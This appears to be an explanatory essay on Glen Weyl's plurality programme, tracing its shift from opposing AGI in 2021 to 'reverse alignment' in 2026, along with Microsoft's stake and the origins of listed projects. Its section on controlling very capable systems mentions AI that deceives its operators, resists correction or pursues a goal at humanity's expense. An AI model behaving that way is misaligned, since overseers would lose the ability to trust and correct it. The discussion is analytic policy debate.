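Weyl first presented this work as an alternative to building AGI. In 2021, he and his co-authors wanted funders to stop treating human-level machines as the goal and to support other kinds of technology. By 2026, he was mainly asking for investment in institutions alongside frontier AI (the most capable systems), which makes the work more of a complement than an alternative.

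### The case against human-level machines

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the argument most fully. Weyl was one of its seven authors, four of whom later sat on the Plurality Institute's first steering committee. Its authors opposed the effort by OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook to build independent machines that surpass people. They avoided opposing AGI itself because many of them thought it was too poorly defined.

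The economic argument starts with the difference between replacing workers and creating new work for them. From 1947 to 1987, technology created new tasks for American workers about as fast as it eliminated old ones. Since then, it has eliminated tasks faster than it has created them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the rise in wage inequality.

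Siddarth and colleagues think that aiming for human-level performance makes the harm from automation worse. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could get only $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $29. If the employer switches to the machine, the employer saves $1 an hour and the worker loses $10. If the machine cost $5, the employer would save $25, more than enough to cover the worker's loss. The net harm is therefore greatest when machines are only just good enough to replace people. They favour work on tasks that people do badly, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which helps medical researchers without replacing them.

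This is a better argument against stopping at human-level AI than against going past it, where the savings are largest. Much then depends on who receives those savings. Siddarth and colleagues doubt promises to share them later. They acknowledge that the automation behind their wage figures did not use today's AI tools.

Their objection to autonomy is more philosophical, because they see intelligence as something that groups have more than individuals do. Early humans with modern anatomy improved their stone tools very slowly when they lacked ways to share and preserve knowledge. On this view, a machine that works alone lacks much of what makes people capable. It is also more exposed to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimises for it. For example, software that maximises clicks may promote outrage. A system with a narrow job and people checking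 its work is less likely to go wrong in this way.

This part of the argument has held up poorly as a forecast. Language models learn from an enormous record of human communication, so in one sense they are as social as the paper proposed, but companies have still used them to build agents that work independently. Weyl now writes about an "explosion" of such agents and about models that help build their successors. The warning about badly chosen targets has held up better, because it matters more as machines become more capable.

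The remaining objection is that a few people control too much money. In a single year, Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI, or nearly $7 million for each of its roughly 150 employees at the time. Siddarth and colleagues compare this with Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, which had a similar ratio of investment to staff in 1975. The comparison is overdrawn, because OpenAI was spending one company's budget and Gosplan was planning a national economy. But a small group can still build its values into a technology that everyone else has to use.

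### What Weyl wanted to fund instead

Siddarth and colleagues wanted many kinds of technology that work with people, let people help set the goals, and build on one another. They deliberately avoided naming a single rival to AGI. They proposed paying people for data and labour, giving communities a say over models built from their data, and studying how new technologies affect jobs once they are in use. Companies would also report whether their products concentrate wealth and power, much as many already report their environmental effects.

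The best precedents for this work come from the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at the Pentagon's research agency, funded work that led to the internet. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows. Both men wanted computers to help people think and work together, and what they started became at least as important as anything AI produced in the following decades. But a laboratory pursuing general intelligence can also produce the kind of tool Weyl wants. AlphaFold, for example, came from a company whose stated purpose was to "solve intelligence".

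In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) adds a theory of why diversity is worth protecting. He thinks that AI's leading advocates want to replace the variety of human intelligence with one general kind, and that Web3's advocates treat people as isolated individuals. He offers plurality as an alternative to both.

Weyl also gives a statistical reason for favouring support that crosses group lines, as Pol.is does. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If they all read the same newspaper and always agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Weyl applies similar reasoning to knowledge. Economists and sociologists start from conflicting assumptions, and he would rather build connections between their fields than merge them into one.

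The example is a good reason to consult different people, and perhaps different AI systems, but it does not show that a single general system would be impossible or useless. Weyl concedes that plural institutions may be too complicated for the public to understand and accept. He calls this perhaps the most serious challenge to his programme.

### From opposing AGI to preparing for it

Weyl, Evans and White (2026) set out the current position in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay that *Noema* published on 21 July 2026 with the support of a 23-member coalition. James Evans also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Chris White directs the Microsoft lab that houses Weyl's group. The three argue that societies need "reverse alignment", which means changing institutions, laws and skills so that people can use AI systems safely and share the benefits. Alignment, by contrast,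 means making the AI systems compatible with human values.

They expect three kinds of failure if this does not happen:

- **Productivity without prosperity.** Employers reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so the gains do not reach them.
- **Execution without verification.** AI makes text, images and code very cheap to produce, but people still have to check the results and take responsibility for them.
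- **Capacity without constraint.** AI makes surveillance and law enforcement cheaper, so a government can act against more people than the courts can protect.

The essay pairs these dangers with twelve areas for investment. To limit state power, for instance, governments would keep permanent records of decisions made with AI, and the public would get legal models for challenging them. Workers would have digital credentials that employers in any state could read. Training data would be sold in a market, at prices based on measurements AI companies already make when training models.

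Weyl and colleagues recognise that new institutions can do harm too. India's digital identity and payment systems gave hundreds of millions of people access to financial services. But some of the poorest people went without food rations and pensions when identity checks failed, and the system's central biometric database could help a government watch its citizens.

On the Collaboratory's page, Microsoft Research calls this institutional work the "missing half" of AI investment. Neither the page nor the essay gives a dollar figure for either half. Governments already spend heavily on schools, courts and job training, so the missing half looks small only if it means new work to adapt those institutions to AI.

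In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues wrote that partial reforms could no more fix the dominant kind of AI than a more diverse aristocracy could have fixed pre-revolutionary France. They warned that some of this reform work might even do harm by making the industry look respectable. In 2026, by contrast, Weyl and his co-authors write that alignment researchers have "rightly focused" on human values, and that their aim is "not to temper enthusiasm for what AI can do".

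They do not explain the shift. AI had become much more capable in the meantime, which made it harder to call the pursuit unproductive. A broad coalition that includes a Microsoft vice president would also have struggled to agree on opposing frontier AI.

Some of the agenda still competes with mainstream AI. A communal model presents an issue from the viewpoint of a user's union or congregation, while a general assistant serves each person separately. But a communal model could run on a frontier model from OpenAI or Microsoft, so it is more a different way to use the technology than an alternative to building it.

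### Microsoft's stake

Weyl's employer, Microsoft, is one of the main investors in the technology he criticised. In *How AI Fails Us*, he and his co-authors called Microsoft's investment in OpenAI "perhaps the most extreme example" of centralisation and disclosed that the company employed some of them. Three of the seven authors had Microsoft affiliations.

The 2026 essay is less direct, mentioning Microsoft only in its author biographies although it discusses Anthropic at length. It also recommends VeriTrail, a tool that traces AI-generated claims to their sources, without mentioning that Microsoft Research developed it.

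Microsoft's stake in AGI has meanwhile grown. In Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Mustafa Suleyman discusses the new contract Microsoft signed with OpenAI in October 2025. He no longer runs the company's consumer products, and his team now trains its own frontier models.

The best defence of working inside Microsoft is access to its data, products and leaders. A company that trains large models knows which data it used and how much each addition helped, so it could test Weyl's data market in ways outsiders could not. It can also build identity and provenance tools into products that many people already use. Its leaders sometimes listen, as Satya Nadella did when he took up the phrase "data dignity".

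However, adopting a phrase is much easier than adopting a policy. There is no public sign that Microsoft has paid for training data under Weyl's scheme or changed a frontier model because of his group's research, either of which would be the clearest evidence of his influence. His access to senior leaders may also have declined. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Glen Weyl update and interview* (2020), he said he had "moved on from being a researcher" to advise Microsoft's senior leaders, but he returned to research two years later.

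The group can probably improve how Microsoft uses AI in particular areas. It is much less likely to persuade the company to stop pursuing more capable systems, and Weyl no longer seems to be asking for that. The 2021 warning about making the industry look respectable therefore also applies to his own group.

### The difference in scale

The Plurality Institute spent about $299,500 in 2024, if the public figures are right. Microsoft invested more than 3,300 times as much, $1 billion, in OpenAI in a single deal before the current boom. Scully reports that at a RadicalxChange event in August 2026, Weyl compared AI spending with the building of the railways, suggested that it might exceed the Apollo and Manhattan projects combined, and called social investment in adapting to AI "minimal". The Collaboratory's budget is not public, so the institute's accounts show only part of the funding available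 to Weyl.

Weyl answered in 2022 that plural technology needs much less money. He wrote that Taiwan had built perhaps the world's most technologically sophisticated democracy with about a thousandth of the investment that had gone into AI and Web3. Software for public consultation is cheap to copy. Wikipedia also runs on a tiny fraction of Google's budget but supplies much of the value of Google's searches.

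Taiwan had advantages that the spending comparison leaves out, including a skilled community of volunteer programmers and a government ready to work with them after mass protests in 2014. Weyl also cited the country's low death toll from Covid-19, which was then under a thousand but rose above 10,000 before the end of 2022.

The low-cost argument does not fit the newer agenda well. An online consultation may need only a small team, but retraining workers, rebuilding unemployment insurance and helping courts handle more cases would take large public budgets. Weyl and his co-authors call for "large-scale, coordinated investments". The institute and the Collaboratory can supply ideas and prototypes for most of the programme, but governments or large companies would have to pay to carry it out.

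### Controlling very capable systems

People who expect AGI soon have a more basic objection, which is that fairer courts and better public consultations will not make a machine safe if it can deceive its operators or resist correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the well-known example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal at humanity's expense. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so keep checking with them. Both wrote before *How AI Fails Us* and were not responding to Weyl.

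Siddarth and colleagues' answer was to avoid building such machines. They preferred limited systems that depend on people, and they argued that Russell's proposal already moves away from autonomy and towards their position. Their approach would reduce the danger if every capable developer followed it, but the paper offers no way to make them do so. The 2026 essay largely leaves the technical problem to alignment researchers and focuses on what happens if they succeed.

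Some people who take AGI seriously accept that division of labour. *alignment is not all you need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that human-level AI may arrive within a few years. It argues that even if developers could control such AI, they might still race one another into unsafe releases, one of them could gain permanent political or military power, and people whose work no longer had value would lose their bargaining power. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *reverse alignment* calls Weyl's argument plausible and encourages more people to work on it, but warns that it would be very hard to carry out. Both posts support the case for better institutions, but not as a substitute for technical control.

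Institutions could help with control by slowing development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments could do this. The assembly would need some way to enforce its decisions. Weyl and colleagues describe how a government enforced one of its own in June 2026, when the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models and the company disabled both models for everyone within hours. The order worked because Anthropic complied and could switch the models off. A similar order would not work against a developer that refused, or once other people had copies of the models.

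Weyl's 2021 dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander does little to settle this question. They argued about technocracy, or how far society should rely on experts and formal methods. That debate is relevant to who should make decisions about AI, but not to whether anyone can control a machine more capable than its operators.

### Who built the projects that Microsoft lists?

In November 2025, Microsoft Research listed 16 examples of plural technology and wrote that partners had deployed such tools "in collaboration with Microsoft Researchers", but five of the best-known examples had quite different origins.

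| Project | Who built or ran it | Connection to Weyl |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Twitter, now X | Uses a principle he promotes |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | A close collaborator co-founded the second organisation |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI, which gave grants to outside teams | Microsoft does not specify one |
| Engaged California | California's state government | His group says it studies and supports the project |
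| Team Mirai | Takahiro Anno and his political party | His group says it studies and supports the party's methods |

Community Notes lets users add context to misleading posts, and it publishes a note only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. According to Weyl and colleagues, the notes roughly halve resharing of the posts they accompany. It is the most successful example of bridging, but Twitter introduced it in 2021, the year before the Collaboratory began, so the group can't have designed the original. Weyl and others in his circle could have influenced it earlier. Microsoft's link for the project leads to an essay by Vitalik Buterin, Weyl's co-author on soulbound tokens, and isn't evidence of a collaboration with X.

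The connection is stronger for Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Pol.is to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the result. Divya Siddarth, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, also co-wrote *How AI Fails Us* and the Collaboratory's first announcement. So the experiment came out of Weyl's intellectual circle, even though other organisations ran it.

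Microsoft has since described the Collaboratory more modestly. As of 2026, it says the group studies and supports civic projects such as Engaged California and Team Mirai, which is easier to believe than a general claim of joint deployment. Microsoft had earlier mentioned giving design advice to governments and parties, but did not identify any feature that came from the group.

Team Mirai may be the best example of Weyl's ideas spreading without his organisations building anything. The party uses AI to collect and sort voters' suggestions, an approach close to the one Tang promoted in Taiwan. *Plurality* also sold well in Japan. The party has won seats in the national legislature, but voters could have supported it for many other reasons, such as its founder or its policies, so its success is weak evidence that this way of consulting people works better than the usual ones.
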